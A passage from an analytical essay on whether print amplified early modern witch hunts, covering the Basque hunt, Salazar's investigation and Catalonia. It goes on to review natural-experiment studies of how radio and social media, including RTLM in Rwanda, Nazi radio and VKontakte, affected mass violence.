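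The middle rows matter most for the argument about print. Suppose that a court's habits put r at 0.9, and that a printed treatise made its judges slightly readier to act on denunciations, raising r to 1.1. The treatise would have changed each decision by about a fifth and multiplied the deaths many times over. A treatise that only weakly amplified single decisions could therefore come close to causing a large hunt. Anything else that moved r past 1, such as a frightened prince or a new commissioner, could have had a similarly large effect, as could anything that moved it back. A rule against arresting people on the word of other suspects would lower r directly, however many names the torturer obtained.

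### A rumour crosses the Pyrenees

Spanish inquisitors had such a rule, but in 1609 some stopped following it. The Basque hunt that followed is the best documented in Europe because the officials involved argued about it for years and sent their records to Madrid.

The accusations began in the Pays de Labourd, on the French side of the Pyrenees. The Danish folklorist Henningsen (2020), in *Enciclopedia de la brujería*, describes nobles and town officials accusing one another of witchcraft in a struggle for local power. In 1608, two nobles complained to King Henry IV that witches had overrun the district. The king's commissioners, chiefly the Bordeaux judge Pierre de Lancre, spent the summer and autumn of 1609 there, with authority to torture suspects and pass death sentences on the spot. De Lancre's own book supports a count of eleven burnings. A well-informed Spanish inquisitor put the figure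 at more than eighty, but the original records have disappeared.

The rumour reached Spain before de Lancre had begun. In December 1608 María de Ximildegui, a woman of about twenty, came home from the French coast to Zugarramurdi, a village in northern Navarre. She said she had belonged to a coven in France and had attended its gatherings in Zugarramurdi too, and she began naming neighbours. One of them, María de Jureteguía, denied it at first. Ximildegui told her story in such detail that the listeners came to believe her and pressed Jureteguía to confess. Jureteguía fainted, then confessed and named her aunt as her teacher.

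Within four weeks at least ten people had confessed in the parish church and asked their neighbours' pardon, as the historian Lu Ann Homza recounts in *Village Infernos and Witches' Advocates*. The neighbours were willing to drop the matter, and Henningsen thinks it would have ended in reconciliation if nobody had told the Inquisition. But someone did, and by February 1609 the tribunal at Logroño, which covered Navarre, had locked up four alleged ringleaders and six others who had come to take back their confessions.

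In March the Suprema, the Inquisition's governing council in Madrid, sent the tribunal fourteen questions intended to establish whether the suspects had really gone anywhere. *Los documentos de Alonso de Salazar Frías* (Henningsen, 2020) lists several, including whether the witches had heard clocks, bells or dogs on the way to the sabbath, and whether people asleep in the same room had noticed that they were missing. This caution was in keeping with instructions of 1526, which barred inquisitors from arresting anyone solely because other witches had accused them.

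The Logroño inquisitors continued regardless. After months in prison all ten suspects had confessed, and their evidence led to the arrest of 16 more people from Zugarramurdi and neighbouring Urdax, which together had just over 600 inhabitants. Five people from other places brought the total to 31. One night a gaoler overheard Jureteguía's aunt tell her that she could not confess because she was no witch and it was all lies. Jureteguía replied that nobody would let her aunt out until she confessed, true or not, and that she had done so herself. The tribunal left this conversation out of its record.

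### The burning, the pamphlet and the children

In the second half of 1609 one of the inquisitors, Juan de Valle Alvarado, toured the border with an edict that urged people to confess and to report others. Nobody responded in the Cinco Villas, five small places west of Zugarramurdi. At his request, the local priests then described the witches' rites from the pulpit in full detail, and people began to confess. The bishop of Pamplona later reported that even the old people there had not known what a sabbath was.

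Historians disagree about what the preachers added. Henningsen suggests that the theologians' version of witchcraft had so little place in everyday belief that preachers had to teach it afresh before each mass hunt. Homza replies that Navarre had its own terrifying traditions about witches, and that villagers and clergy took ideas from each other. There is evidence for both views. Suspects in Navarrese trials of the 1520s had already described flying ointment, a devil in the form of a goat and nearly everything else that suspects confessed in 1609. But in the Cinco Villas nobody confessed to such things until the priests had spoken.

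On 7 and 8 November 1610 the Inquisition held an auto de fe in Logroño, a public ceremony at which officials read out crimes and sentences. About 30,000 people came. Of the 31 people accused of witchcraft, 11 were sentenced to burn, ten for refusing to admit their guilt and one for having taught others. Five of the 11 had already died in prison, so the executioners burned their bones with an effigy of each. Clerks read the confessions aloud, including stories of older witches making children guard toads. A French nobleman attended in disguise, and his servants took notes throughout.

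A printed pamphlet followed within weeks. Its printer, Juan de Mongastón of Logroño, had also supplied the tall paper hats that the condemned wore at the ceremony, according to *Una relación inquisitorial sobre la brujería navarra* (Navajas Twose and Sáinz Varela, 2010). He told readers that the account would help every Christian watch over his house and family. A rival version came out in Burgos in 1611, and de Lancre translated Mongastón's text into French for his own book in 1612. Like the German news-sheets, these texts reported a trial that had already happened.

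The inquisitors expected the burning to end the matter, but cases then appeared in more than fifty places across Navarre and the Basque provinces. Other explanations for this spread are stronger than amplification by print, although the pamphlet was on sale while the cases multiplied. The panic had begun to spread in the autumn of 1610, before there was a pamphlet, when the authorities sent preachers into the mountains. Most villagers there could not read and spoke only Basque, and the pamphlet was in Castilian. Some priests may have translated it from the pulpit, but they already had the confessions from the ceremony and lurid news from France.

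Children drove this phase. Night after night they dreamed that someone took them from their beds to the sabbath, and eventually adults asked who it was. In Aranaz, a boy pressed by his father named a shepherd called Iricia, and the father held a dagger to Iricia's chest to find out why he had bewitched his son. The next day thirty more children accused Iricia. After an official sent him to Logroño as a prisoner, the children agreed that a sixty-year-old woman was now taking them. When she was arrested, they accused another woman. The accusations could continue without torturing suspects for names, because the same children could name someone new after every arrest.

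An adult who called a neighbour a witch risked a lawsuit for slander. Homza points out that nobody could sue a child, and that some adults bribed children to make accusations with gifts as small as a single chestnut. Other parents, sincerely terrified, questioned their children for weeks, became convinced that the children were serving the Devil, and turned on the people they blamed. Villagers tied suspects to trees through winter nights or made them sit with their feet in water until it froze, and several people died. In Lesaca, one of the Cinco Villas, a visiting Jesuit reported that 200 of the 300 inhabitants had been accused.

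### Salazar's 1,802 cases

By March 1611 the Inquisition had the names of 1,946 people who had confessed or were under suspicion. The Suprema offered an amnesty to anyone who confessed by a set date, and sent Alonso de Salazar Frías, a canon lawyer and the tribunal's most junior inquisitor, to administer it. When the tribunal voted on the Zugarramurdi suspects in June 1610, Salazar alone had thought the evidence against the principal defendant too weak for a death sentence, though he proposed torturing her instead.

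He travelled from 22 May 1611 to 10 January 1612 and dealt with 1,802 cases. He absolved 1,384 children (girls under twelve and boys under fourteen). He reconciled 290 older people to the Church, 190 of them under twenty, and absolved 41 adults under light suspicion. Another 81 people took back earlier confessions, and six said they had relapsed. At least 87% of the people in this supposed sect were therefore children or teenagers.

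Salazar tested the suspects' stories wherever he could. He had 36 people questioned separately about where nine sabbaths took place and where the Devil's throne stood, and their answers almost never matched. Doctors and apothecaries examined 22 jars of supposed poisons and flying ointment, tried some of the contents on animals, and found them harmless. Suspects admitted they had faked them to satisfy their persecutors. One girl described a trip to the sabbath, but her mother had kept a hand on her all night and found that she never left the bed.

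Salazar also collected evidence of coercion. María Martín de Legara, a servant aged 31, had confessed in 1609 and named 66 neighbours and acquaintances. She told Salazar that her employer, the parish priest of Lesaca, had threatened her and coached her on what to say. The Inquisition later made the priest its local commissioner. Salazar cited 17 records of coercion, and commissioners had taken a direct part in about half of the cases. He estimated that at least three-quarters of those who had come forward had falsely accused themselves and others, and he reported finding no sign of any real act of witchcraft.

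Salazar's colleagues said that he was merely defending his own vote of 1610, and he did have a stake in the result. The surviving papers largely support him, but historians can check only part of his account because seven of the eight volumes of his records are lost. Henningsen could compare 45 of Salazar's roughly 400 references with the originals. These came mostly from the volume on people who retracted their confessions, which contains the cases most favourable to him.

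In his March 1612 report to the Suprema, Salazar wrote that "there were neither witches nor bewitched until they were talked and written about". His examples concern speech and official action, not printing. At Olague, near Pamplona, suspects told him the trouble had started when a friar came to preach about witches. In another valley, where nobody had reported any witchcraft, Salazar had the amnesty proclaimed as a courtesy to the local officials, and boys were confessing within eight days. He blamed the general belief in witches on the auto de fe, the edict calling for denunciations and the inquisitor's tour. He thought publicity created witches and proposed silence as the remedy. Most of the publicity he described came from the Church.

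### The rules of 1614 and the other courts

The three inquisitors argued for two more years, sometimes so loudly that people in the street could hear them. Salazar's colleagues wrote that the Devil had blinded him. In 1614 the Suprema called him to Madrid, and on 29 August it issued 32 articles that closely followed his proposals.

The new rules made witchcraft extremely hard to prove, though they did not deny that witches existed. Before arresting anyone, inquisitors had to look for outside evidence that a suspect had really left home, or that witchcraft had really harmed a child, animal or crop. They had to record any violence behind a confession and let people withdraw confessions without punishment. They could act only if they were unanimous, and then had to consult Madrid. Preachers were to explain that storms and bad harvests came from the weather or were God's punishment for sin. The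 Suprema also lifted the penalties and disgrace it had imposed on the victims of 1610 and their families.

These articles cut the link in the chain between being named and being arrested. The instructions of 1526 already contained much of this, but they had not prevented the burnings of 1610. The rules made a difference in 1614 because the council enforced them against its own tribunal. It still refused two of Salazar's requests, which were to drop witches from the list of sins that priests read out every Lent and to put three of the Inquisition's local commissioners on trial.

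Homza shows, from Pamplona records that earlier researchers had not consulted, that local courts helped end the hunt. Older histories gave Salazar nearly all the credit. While the inquisitors were losing control of the hunt, accused villagers were suing their accusers in the royal and bishop's courts of Navarre, and they won several cases. In 1611 those courts began prosecuting clergy and villagers who had tormented suspects. The royal court sentenced some local officials to years of exile, and the bishop's court confined the priest of Errazu to the village church for two months. Before Salazar set out, the bishop of Pamplona wrote to the head of the Inquisition that most of the affair was fiction and slander. The Logroño tribunal protested that the royal judges were interfering, but the Suprema told it not to obstruct them.

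This help reached people unevenly. In Olague, three very poor suspects ended up in court for shouting insults back at neighbours who had attacked them, and were ruined by the costs. People convicted of tormenting suspects often resisted their penalties. But a suspect in Navarre could turn to three sets of judges, two of which were punishing witch-hunters by 1611, while Junius in Bamberg had only one commission.

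### Catalonia, where the Inquisition could not stop the killing

The Suprema sent its rules to every tribunal under the Spanish crown, yet one of the worst hunts in the western Mediterranean began in Catalonia that same year. Alcoberro (2014), in *The Catalan Church and the Witch Hunt*, explains that local royal and baronial courts ran the trials, usually on the initiative of town councils. Lords could impose death sentences in about two-thirds of Catalan territory, and Catalan law limited what the Inquisition could do there. Before 1614, inquisitors had often taken suspects to Barcelona and freed them. Once the trials multiplied, the inquisitors lacked the staff and authority to continue this, and local courts hanged some of the women the Inquisition had released.

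Trials became widespread after the storms and floods of autumn 1617. Chroniclers called 1617 "the year of the deluge", and printers in Seville and Paris sold sheets about the floods.

Estimates of the deaths differ widely. An older estimate is 400 between 1618 and 1622, while Navajas Twose and Sáinz Varela mention in passing just over sixty hangings. An inquisitorial document of 1620 refers to more than a thousand, but that was hearsay from officials who wanted the trials stopped. Alcoberro nevertheless thinks 400 is probably too low. In a population approaching 500,000, 400 deaths would be one person in 1,250 in five years, about twice the rate that Württemberg reached over several generations.

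In the Catalan hunt, courts also produced suspects by hiring travelling witch-finders, who claimed to recognise a witch by sight. A Frenchman, Laurent Calmell, went from town to town in Roussillon while officials ordered the women to stand at their doors, and he pointed out the ones he said were witches. Officials then searched those women for marks and tortured them. Some lawyers agreed to handle a whole trial for fifteen or twenty crowns if the woman hanged, and for very little if she did not.

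Another witch-finder, Cosme Soler, admitted to the Inquisition in 1617 that twelve women had died because of him. The inquisitors released him after thirteen days on his promise to give up the work, and he then started hunts around Vic and Manresa. In 1619 the inquisitors sent Calmell to the galleys for ten years. Witch-finders like these could start a hunt in a town that had no earlier suspects to torture, much as the German witch commissioners carried their methods between territories.

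The king's government intervened in 1621 by asking the Catalan bishops whether to grant a general pardon and whether to give all witch cases to the Inquisition. It enclosed a report on the abuses. Seven bishops replied. The bishop of Lleida opposed a pardon because it would suggest that most Catalan women were witches, and he pointed approvingly to Germany, where he believed inquisitors had punished 32,000 people in 150 years. The bishop of Vic, where some of the worst killing had taken place, wrote that anyone who called witches' deeds dreams had not read the many serious ancient and modern authors that he had.

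The bishop of Vic's letter is rare evidence of a powerful official citing books as his reason for letting trials go on. He had probably read some of them in print, and he added that trials in places under his authority had confirmed his view. But his side lost, and Alcoberro considers the survey the decisive step towards ending the Catalan hunt because it united the crown, the bishops and the Inquisition against the local courts.

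Catalonia and Navarre had the same king and the same Inquisition, and presumably similar access to books. They differed in law, weather and banditry, so the comparison cannot isolate a single cause. But it suggests that the 1614 rules saved lives only where someone could impose them on the courts that carried out executions. Even in northern Castile, local authorities at Pancorbo burned five people for witchcraft in 1621.

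### Appeals to Paris

The Parlement of Paris heard appeals from about half of France. Guards brought prisoners to Paris, where judges who knew nobody in their villages questioned them again and examined the evidence. The historian Alfred Soman counted more than a thousand witchcraft appeals in the court's registers between the 1560s and 1640. The judges confirmed only about a hundred death sentences. In 1624 they made the appeal automatic, so that frightened or penniless suspects no longer had to ask for it.

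The appeal registers overstate how well French suspects were protected, because they leave out women whom village judges hanged before they could appeal, and there were certainly some before 1624. Even so, the pattern fits the statistical link between stronger states and fewer trials. It also limits how much we can blame on print, because the appeal judges almost certainly knew of Bodin's manual, which was published in Paris, yet they kept overturning most of the death sentences that reached them.

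The Labourd hunt of 1609 took place in France but outside the territory of the Parlement of Paris, under a commission that could execute people without waiting for an appeal. By the higher estimate, de Lancre's commission executed nearly as many people in a few months as the Parlement of Paris did in three-quarters of a century.

### What the printed sceptics achieved

Printers also sold books against the trials. In 1563 Johann Weyer, physician to the Duke of Cleves, published *De praestigiis daemonum* ("On the Tricks of Demons"). He accepted that the Devil was real, but argued that most of the women courts were burning were old, ill and deluded, and needed a doctor or a priest. The English country gentleman Reginald Scot went further in *The Discoverie of Witchcraft* (1584). He denied that witches had any power and explained how conjurors did their tricks.

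Large hunts continued after these books appeared, which we would not expect if print had changed practice quickly. Weyer published as the Wiesensteig executions were ending, and both great German waves came later. Bodin devoted part of his manual to refuting him, and King James VI of Scotland attacked Weyer and Scot in his own treatise in 1597. England's worst hunt, in which Matthew Hopkins and his associates sent at least a hundred people to their deaths in the eastern counties, began in 1645, sixty-one years after Scot's book. The trials might have been worse without the sceptics, but it is hard to find a court that changed its practice because of either man.

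Friedrich Spee, a German Jesuit who had heard the confessions of condemned witches, published *Cautio criminalis* ("Caution in Criminal Cases") anonymously in 1631, the year the Bamberg hunt ended. He described a chain of denunciations that was bound to find witches. In his account, judges took a bad life as proof of witchcraft and dismissed a good one, saying that witches always pretended to be virtuous. Torture then forced the suspect to confess and name others. He wrote that the same methods would make any judge, priest or bishop confess to witchcraft.

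Johann Philipp von Schönborn, who became bishop of Würzburg in 1642 and archbishop of Mainz in 1647, stopped the trials in his lands. He had known Spee, and the philosopher Leibniz later recorded hearing from Schönborn how Spee had influenced him, though their personal acquaintance may have mattered more than Spee's printed book. Christian Thomasius, a law professor at Halle, drew on Spee when he attacked witch trials in print in 1701. In 1714 the king of Prussia ordered his courts to send him every witchcraft sentence involving torture or death for approval. By then, 83 years after Spee's book appeared, German courts were already trying few witches.

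Judges were probably easier to persuade in favor of the trials than against them. A treatise urging judges to believe denunciations gave them a reason to do what frightened subjects already wanted. Weyer and Spee asked judges to resist that pressure, doubt sworn confessions and admit that earlier verdicts had killed innocent people.

Salazar's reports achieved more, and faster, without being printed. He wrote them for a few superiors who could overrule his tribunal, and the Suprema turned most of his proposals into rules 29 months after receiving the first report. The reports stayed in the Inquisition's archive, but later researchers couldn't find them because the shelf numbers had changed. Henningsen located them in 1967.

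## Radio, social media and mass violence: natural experiments

The study of 553 cities could not separate the effect of the *Malleus* from everything else that changed at the same time, because every city had the same edition count in any given year. Radio and social media allow a better comparison. A hill can block a radio signal to one village but not to the next, and a website can catch on early in one city for reasons unrelated to local hatreds. Studies that use such accidents to compare otherwise similar places are called natural experiments.

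The method works only if the places were alike apart from the accident, so most disputes about these studies are over whether they were. It also measures only differences between places. If a radio station emboldened a whole government, villages with and without a signal would both suffer, and the comparison would miss that harm. Leeson and Russ's decade baselines hid any Europe-wide effect of print for the same reason.

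### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had seized Rwanda's government organised the killing of at least 500,000 people from the Tutsi minority. State-sponsored militias did most of the killing, but hundreds of thousands of ordinary Hutu also took part, often attacking people from their own village. Violence after independence in 1962 had already driven hundreds of thousands of Tutsi abroad, and in 1990 an army made up mainly of Tutsi refugees invaded from Uganda.

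Hutu hardliners founded Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which went on air in July 1993. Its music, gossip and phone-in shows soon made it Rwanda's most popular station. Its presenters called Tutsi *inyenzi*, or cockroaches. After attackers shot down the president's plane in April 1994, the presenters called for the extermination of the Tutsi and made clear that the new government would not punish the killers. They also threatened Hutu who refused to take part.

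The economist Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, estimated how much of each village RTLM could reach. He entered the position and power of its two transmitters into software that engineers use to predict reception, along with a detailed map of Rwanda's hills. His measure of violence was the number of people whom local courts later prosecuted: about 77,000 for organised violence, mainly in militias, and about 433,000 for acting as individuals. The model has this form:

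ln(people prosecuted) = baseline for the commune + b × share of the village with a signal + ...

The model gives each commune, a district containing several villages, its own baseline, so it compares only villages in the same commune. It also adjusts for altitude and distance from the transmitters, since the main transmitter stood in a region that was the political base of leading extremists. The remaining differences in reception come mostly from hills that happened to stand between a village and a transmitter.

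The estimate of b is about 0.5, which means that courts prosecuted 62% to 69% more people in a village with full reception than in a village with none. Very few villages had full reception. On average the signal covered 19% of a village, which would have raised the number of participants by about 10%.

Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants nationwide to RTLM, or 9.9% of the total. The share is 29% for militia violence and 6.5% for individual violence. These shares imply that the station increased participation by a factor of about 1.1 overall and 1.4 in the militias. On these figures, RTLM amplified the genocide, but most participants would have taken part without it.

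Much of the effect on militias came through people who could not receive the station. Prosecutions for militia violence in a village were about 48% higher when the share of people within ten kilometres who had a signal was one standard deviation larger. Coverage farther away made no difference. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that the broadcasts persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited men in nearby villages face to face. A book that reached only judges and preachers could have spread persecution in a similar way.

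Two checks support the estimate. Reception of Radio Rwanda, the government's older and less extreme station, had no effect on prosecutions, so access to radio alone does not explain the result. And in a household survey from 1999 and 2000, mothers in villages with better RTLM reception reported more deaths among their children, especially sons, but only if the family had lived in the village during the genocide. The survey provides evidence that does not depend on prosecutions, which are an imperfect count of killers because fewer witnesses survived to accuse anyone where the killing was most thorough.

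The figure of 51,000 is quite uncertain. More than half of it is individual violence, for which the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Most of the militia figure depends on the effect of neighbouring villages, and the lower end of the 95% interval for that effect is about a quarter of the central estimate. Yanagizawa-Drott also estimates about 50,000 deaths by assuming that deaths were proportional to prosecutions, which he calls speculative.

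### What perpetrators remembered

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Straus had already challenged the popular picture of killers with a machete in one hand and a radio in the other. In 2002 he surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators who had confessed, chosen at random in 15 prisons. Of the 176 who answered whether radio had led them to take part, about 85% said no. Nobody named radio as the main reason. Most said that an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them in person.

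Straus also noted that most of the killing took place in April, while the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. The international tribunal that convicted RTLM's founders listed only about ten cases in which people attacked a person or place after the station named it, nearly all around the capital, Kigali. Straus concluded that the broadcasts had "marginal and conditional effects", such as encouraging hardliners and showing others who was in charge. He still held this view in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's paper.

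The evidence on dates is limited. Straus had transcripts of 34 broadcasts, but only four definitely came from April, the worst month of the killing, and another 11 had no date. If more recordings from April had survived, they might have been just as extreme as the later ones.

Straus's survey and Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate are more compatible than they seem. About 15% of those who answered said that radio led them to take part, which is more than the tenth that Yanagizawa-Drott attributes to the station. A man recruited by a neighbour who had heard RTLM would also truthfully tell Straus that radio was not the reason. Convicted killers had motives to distort their answers, for instance by blaming the authorities. Straus found that those who said radio had incited them were more likely to have led attacks and to have committed more violence. They may have been the local leaders who spread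 the broadcasts' message to other villages, although they may also have listened because they already hated Tutsi.

### Reception and listening

Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, raises a different objection. Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive the station at home, but not whether they listened. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, notes that people in rural Africa often carried radios to the fields or listened in bars and at neighbours' houses. Most Rwandan farmland is on slopes, where reception is better. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then came down and told people what he had heard.

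If so, exposure to the propaganda differed less between villages than the signal did. But this would normally make the estimated effect too small, because people in villages without a signal would also have been exposed. It cannot explain why villages with a signal had more killers. Danning's point about where people lived is stronger. The government had encouraged families to settle on hillsides or in valley bottoms. If the shape of the land affected both where they settled and the predicted signal, the differences in reception would not be fully accidental.

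He also tested whether reception helps to predict violence in villages not used to fit the model. Given two random villages, the full model correctly picked the one with more participants 64.4% of the time, compared with 64.5% without the radio variable. Reception was therefore a poor guide to which villages had the most violence, but a real effect can be too small to improve predictions when villages differ for many other reasons. A village with reception one standard deviation above average had only 12% to 13% more participants.

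Danning cites stronger evidence against the estimate. In 2017 the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm analysed the same reception data by commune instead of by village and found no significant link between reception and the level of killing. Her earlier work had linked better reception to an earlier start to the violence. There are far fewer communes than villages to compare, and communes differ in ways that the village model controls for, so her null result does not refute Yanagizawa-Drott's, but it does mean that his finding depends on small differences between neighbouring villages.

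Those small differences depend on the transmitter data. Yanagizawa-Drott used government records that listed a 1,000-watt transmitter on Mount Muhe in the north-west and a 100-watt one in Kigali. Straus reports that a Rwandan technician told the tribunal that the Muhe transmitter was the weaker one. If the technician was right, the reception map is wrong, and it would be useful to rerun the model with his figures.

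The village comparison cannot measure what RTLM did for the extremists as a national movement. If the station helped them defeat moderates within the government, as Straus thinks it did to some extent, that effect reached every commune and is not included in the 10%. The estimate also assumes that the extremists would not have replaced the station if someone had silenced it. The commander of the UN peacekeepers asked for outside help to jam the signal, but American officials, who put the cost at about $4 million, decided against it.

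### Nazi radio and the massacres of 1348

Germany offers an unusual test because control of its radio stations passed from opponents of the Nazis to the Nazis. Until 1929 the stations broadcast very little politics. The democratic Weimar government then added pro-government political news and kept the Nazis off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, the Nazis took over the stations.

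Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with stronger and weaker signals before and after these changes. They estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930, rather than the 18.2% they received. In March 1933, after only five weeks of Nazi broadcasting, radio accounted for about 2.9 percentage points of their 43.9%. The effect reversed even with signal strength held constant. It's hard to see how a lasting difference between districts, such as wealth or religion, could have produced both results.

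The study also found that radio increased the number of Jews deported from cities before 1942, when deportations still depended heavily on denunciations by neighbours and on local officials. Radio also increased the number of antisemitic letters that people in those cities sent to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938.

To measure predisposition, Adena and colleagues recorded whether people in each town had attacked its Jews during the massacres of 1348–1350, which followed the well-poisoning accusations. Nazi radio had its strongest effect in towns with such a history. In towns that had a Jewish community in 1348–1350 but no massacre, radio reduced both deportations and letters. The pattern was similar when they measured predisposition by votes for an extreme nationalist party in 1924.

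Broadcasts can change what people believe, or they can simply tell people who already hate a group that nobody will punish them for attacking it. The second kind of message might have no effect in a tolerant town, but it could hardly explain the fall in hostile acts there. Some listeners apparently rejected the propaganda and thought worse of the regime.

Differences in radio signal were less accidental in this study than in the Rwandan one. Much of Germany is too flat for hills to create enough variation, so Adena and colleagues also used distance from the transmitters. Broadcasters had placed the transmitters to reach as many listeners as possible, and signal strength was correlated with property taxes, voter turnout and the share of white-collar workers. The researchers adjusted for these factors, then ran 120 tests of whether signal strength was associated with election results from before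 political broadcasting began. Four were significant at the 5% level, compared with about six expected by chance.

That check is most reassuring for the elections, because the same places voted repeatedly and the broadcasts changed in between. There are no earlier figures for the deportations and letters, so the finding about predisposition relies on towns with strong and weak signals being alike in every important way that the researchers didn't measure. The 1348 measure could also reflect something else about a town, such as weak protection by its rulers, although voting in 1924 is a more direct sign of hostility and led to a similar result.

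### VKontakte and hate crime in Russia

Social media let users publish as well as listen, so they can connect people who would never have admitted their views to one another in public. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues studied this using VKontakte, the Russian equivalent of Facebook, in *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019, revised February 2024).

The researchers used chance differences in where VKontakte's first users grew up. Pavel Durov launched the network in October 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University, and at first people could join only by invitation through a student forum. His fellow students then drew in friends and relatives back home. Cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years therefore began using VKontakte earlier, which still affected how many users they had years later. Because some cities always sent many students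 there, the researchers adjusted for the number from each city who had enrolled several years earlier and later.

They matched this to hate crimes recorded between 2007 and 2015 by SOVA, an independent Russian organisation. They measured earlier hostility by each city's 2003 vote for Rodina ("Motherland"), a nationalist and xenophobic party. In the cities where Rodina had done best, a 10% rise in VKontakte use (from 20% of residents to 22%, for example) increased hate crimes by 21.7%. In cities where Rodina had won hardly any votes, the same rise had no effect. The increase was greater for crimes committed by several people, which suggests that the network helped attackers find each other and organise.

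Bursztyn and colleagues measured attitudes separately, in a 2018 online survey of more than 4,000 people in 124 cities. People may lie about their prejudices, so the survey used a list experiment, in which respondents reported only how many statements on a list they agreed with. For a randomly chosen group, the list included an extra statement about feeling annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities. The difference between the groups' average counts gives the share of people who agree with that statement, without identifying anyone.

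A 10% rise in VKontakte use increased this hidden share by 9.5%. If 30% of people in a city had agreed, for example, the share would have risen to about 33%. When the researchers asked people directly, as an ordinary opinion poll does, they found no significant effect. People in cities with more users were more reluctant to admit their prejudices, perhaps because social media had also increased the number of people who opposed such views.

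VKontakte made people more xenophobic on average, but it increased crime only where nationalism was already strong. This matters for experiments on AI persuasion, which mostly measure beliefs, because a change in beliefs did not by itself lead to violence here.

The crime data may be biased, because if activists learn about attacks partly from posts online, a city with more users will seem to have more attacks. But this bias should affect every city, and there was no increase where Rodina was weak, so it would need to be much worse in nationalist cities to explain the result. The study's other main assumption is that the home towns of one group of students affected hate crime only through VKontakte. Adjusting for the home towns of older and younger students makes this plausible but cannot prove it.

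### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the flames of hate*, look at shorter periods than the VKontakte study, which compares cities over several years. They found that when anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook rose in Germany, crimes against refugees rose more in municipalities with many social media users than in similar ones with few. Their natural experiment uses the timing of major Facebook and internet outages. If a town loses its connection while hostile posts are spreading elsewhere, its residents can't see the posts, but their town and neighbours stay the same.

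In an earlier draft, *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2019), Müller and Schwarz wrote that the outages "fully undo" the link between social media and hate crime. In the published abstract, they omit this phrase and conclude that social media "can act as a propagation mechanism" for violent crimes. They also reported in the draft that the effect grew when users interacted more, shrank when other big news distracted them, and was absent for posts unrelated to refugees. These findings make it less likely that the link exists only because Facebook use is higher in towns that are violent for other reasons.

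Bursztyn and colleagues raise the main objection, that the posts may have changed only the dates of the attacks. A man who already intends to attack a refugee hostel may do it on a day when his feed is full of angry posts. If Facebook is down that day, he may do it the following week. Facebook would then be closer to a carrier than an amplifier, because the number of victims would be the same without it.

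The best answer to this objection is a study by Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2023), which Bursztyn and colleagues also summarise. It found that a German law requiring large platforms to remove hateful posts made posts less toxic and reduced hate crimes. Because the law stays in force, attackers could not wait for it to end as they could with an outage. A later study by Müller and Schwarz found that anti-Muslim hate crimes in the United States rose in counties with many Twitter users, but only after Donald Trump's presidential campaign began. As in interwar Germany, the same medium seems to have had different effects when its content changed.

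### Myanmar without a comparison group

Harari's main modern example, the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar, has no comparable natural experiment. In 2018 the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Myanmar called Facebook a useful instrument for people seeking to spread hatred and criticised the company's slow response. The mission noted that for most users in Myanmar Facebook was the internet, and asked for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence.

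That request is a fair summary of what investigators knew. They could document hateful posts and, separately, killings. To estimate Facebook's contribution, they would have needed to compare areas with equal hostility and military activity, some with access to Facebook and some without. The army also carried out much of the violence, and soldiers can act on orders whatever they read online. Investigators face the same difficulty with the riots since 2024 in which fake images circulated.

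The closest thing to a statistical comparison is a 2017 study by Bergren and Bailard, cited by Danning, which found less violent conflict in the parts of Myanmar with more access to mobile phones. This does not rule out a role for Facebook, because phones have many other uses and the study came out too early to cover the army's largest campaign against the Rohingya, which began in August 2017.

### Does hostility have to come first?

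The Nazi radio and VKontakte studies both suggest that the effect of media depends on local conditions, at least for violence. Danning cites two more examples. Chan and colleagues found that broadband internet increased racial hate crimes in the United States only in areas that already had more racism. Weeraratne found that campaigns by Indonesian leaders against the Chinese minority led to riots only where local conditions gave the rhetoric some force.

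The evidence from Rwanda does not settle the question, because Yanagizawa-Drott did not test the effect of earlier hostility. He found that RTLM had less effect where more Hutu had been to primary school. An increase of six percentage points in schooling, or one standard deviation, roughly halved the effect. He suggests this is because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers. The station also had less effect on individual violence where Tutsi made up more of the population, possibly because attacking them seemed riskier.

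Other research that Danning lists has mixed results on whether new media make violence worse. Warren found less collective violence in African countries where more people owned radios. Three studies linked mobile phone coverage to more violence in Africa, but Shapiro and Weidmann found that in Iraq coverage was associated with fewer attacks on government and Coalition troops.

| Medium and place | Source of the comparison | Effect on violence | Stronger where hostility already existed? |
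| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTLM, Rwanda | Hills blocking the signal | About 10% of participants, and 29% in militias | Not tested |
| Nazi radio, Germany | Signal strength | More deportations and antisemitic letters | Yes, and fewer of both in historically tolerant towns |
| VKontakte, Russia | Home towns of the first users | 21.7% more hate crimes for 10% more use | Yes, and no effect where nationalists were weak |
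| Facebook, Germany | Outages | More attacks on refugees when hostile posts increased | The study compares towns by social media use |
| Facebook, Myanmar | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mobile phones, Myanmar | Access to phones | Less violent conflict | Does not fit |
| Mobile phones, Iraq | Phone coverage | Fewer attacks on troops | Does not fit |
| Radio ownership, Africa | Differences between countries | Less collective violence | Does not fit |

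The first five rows concern technologies that people were using to spread hatred, and the last three concern access to a technology in general. People can use a phone to warn others or tip off the police as easily as to call for an attack. With radio, the content of the broadcasts and who controlled the station mattered more than how many people owned a set. Radio Rwanda, which was less extreme than RTLM, had no detectable effect on the killing, and German radio hurt the Nazis until they took control of it.

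These studies probably overstate how harmful new media are in general. Researchers chose Rwanda and Nazi Germany because mass violence had happened there. Countries where equally hateful broadcasts led to no violence would receive much less attention, and a study that found no effect would be harder to publish.

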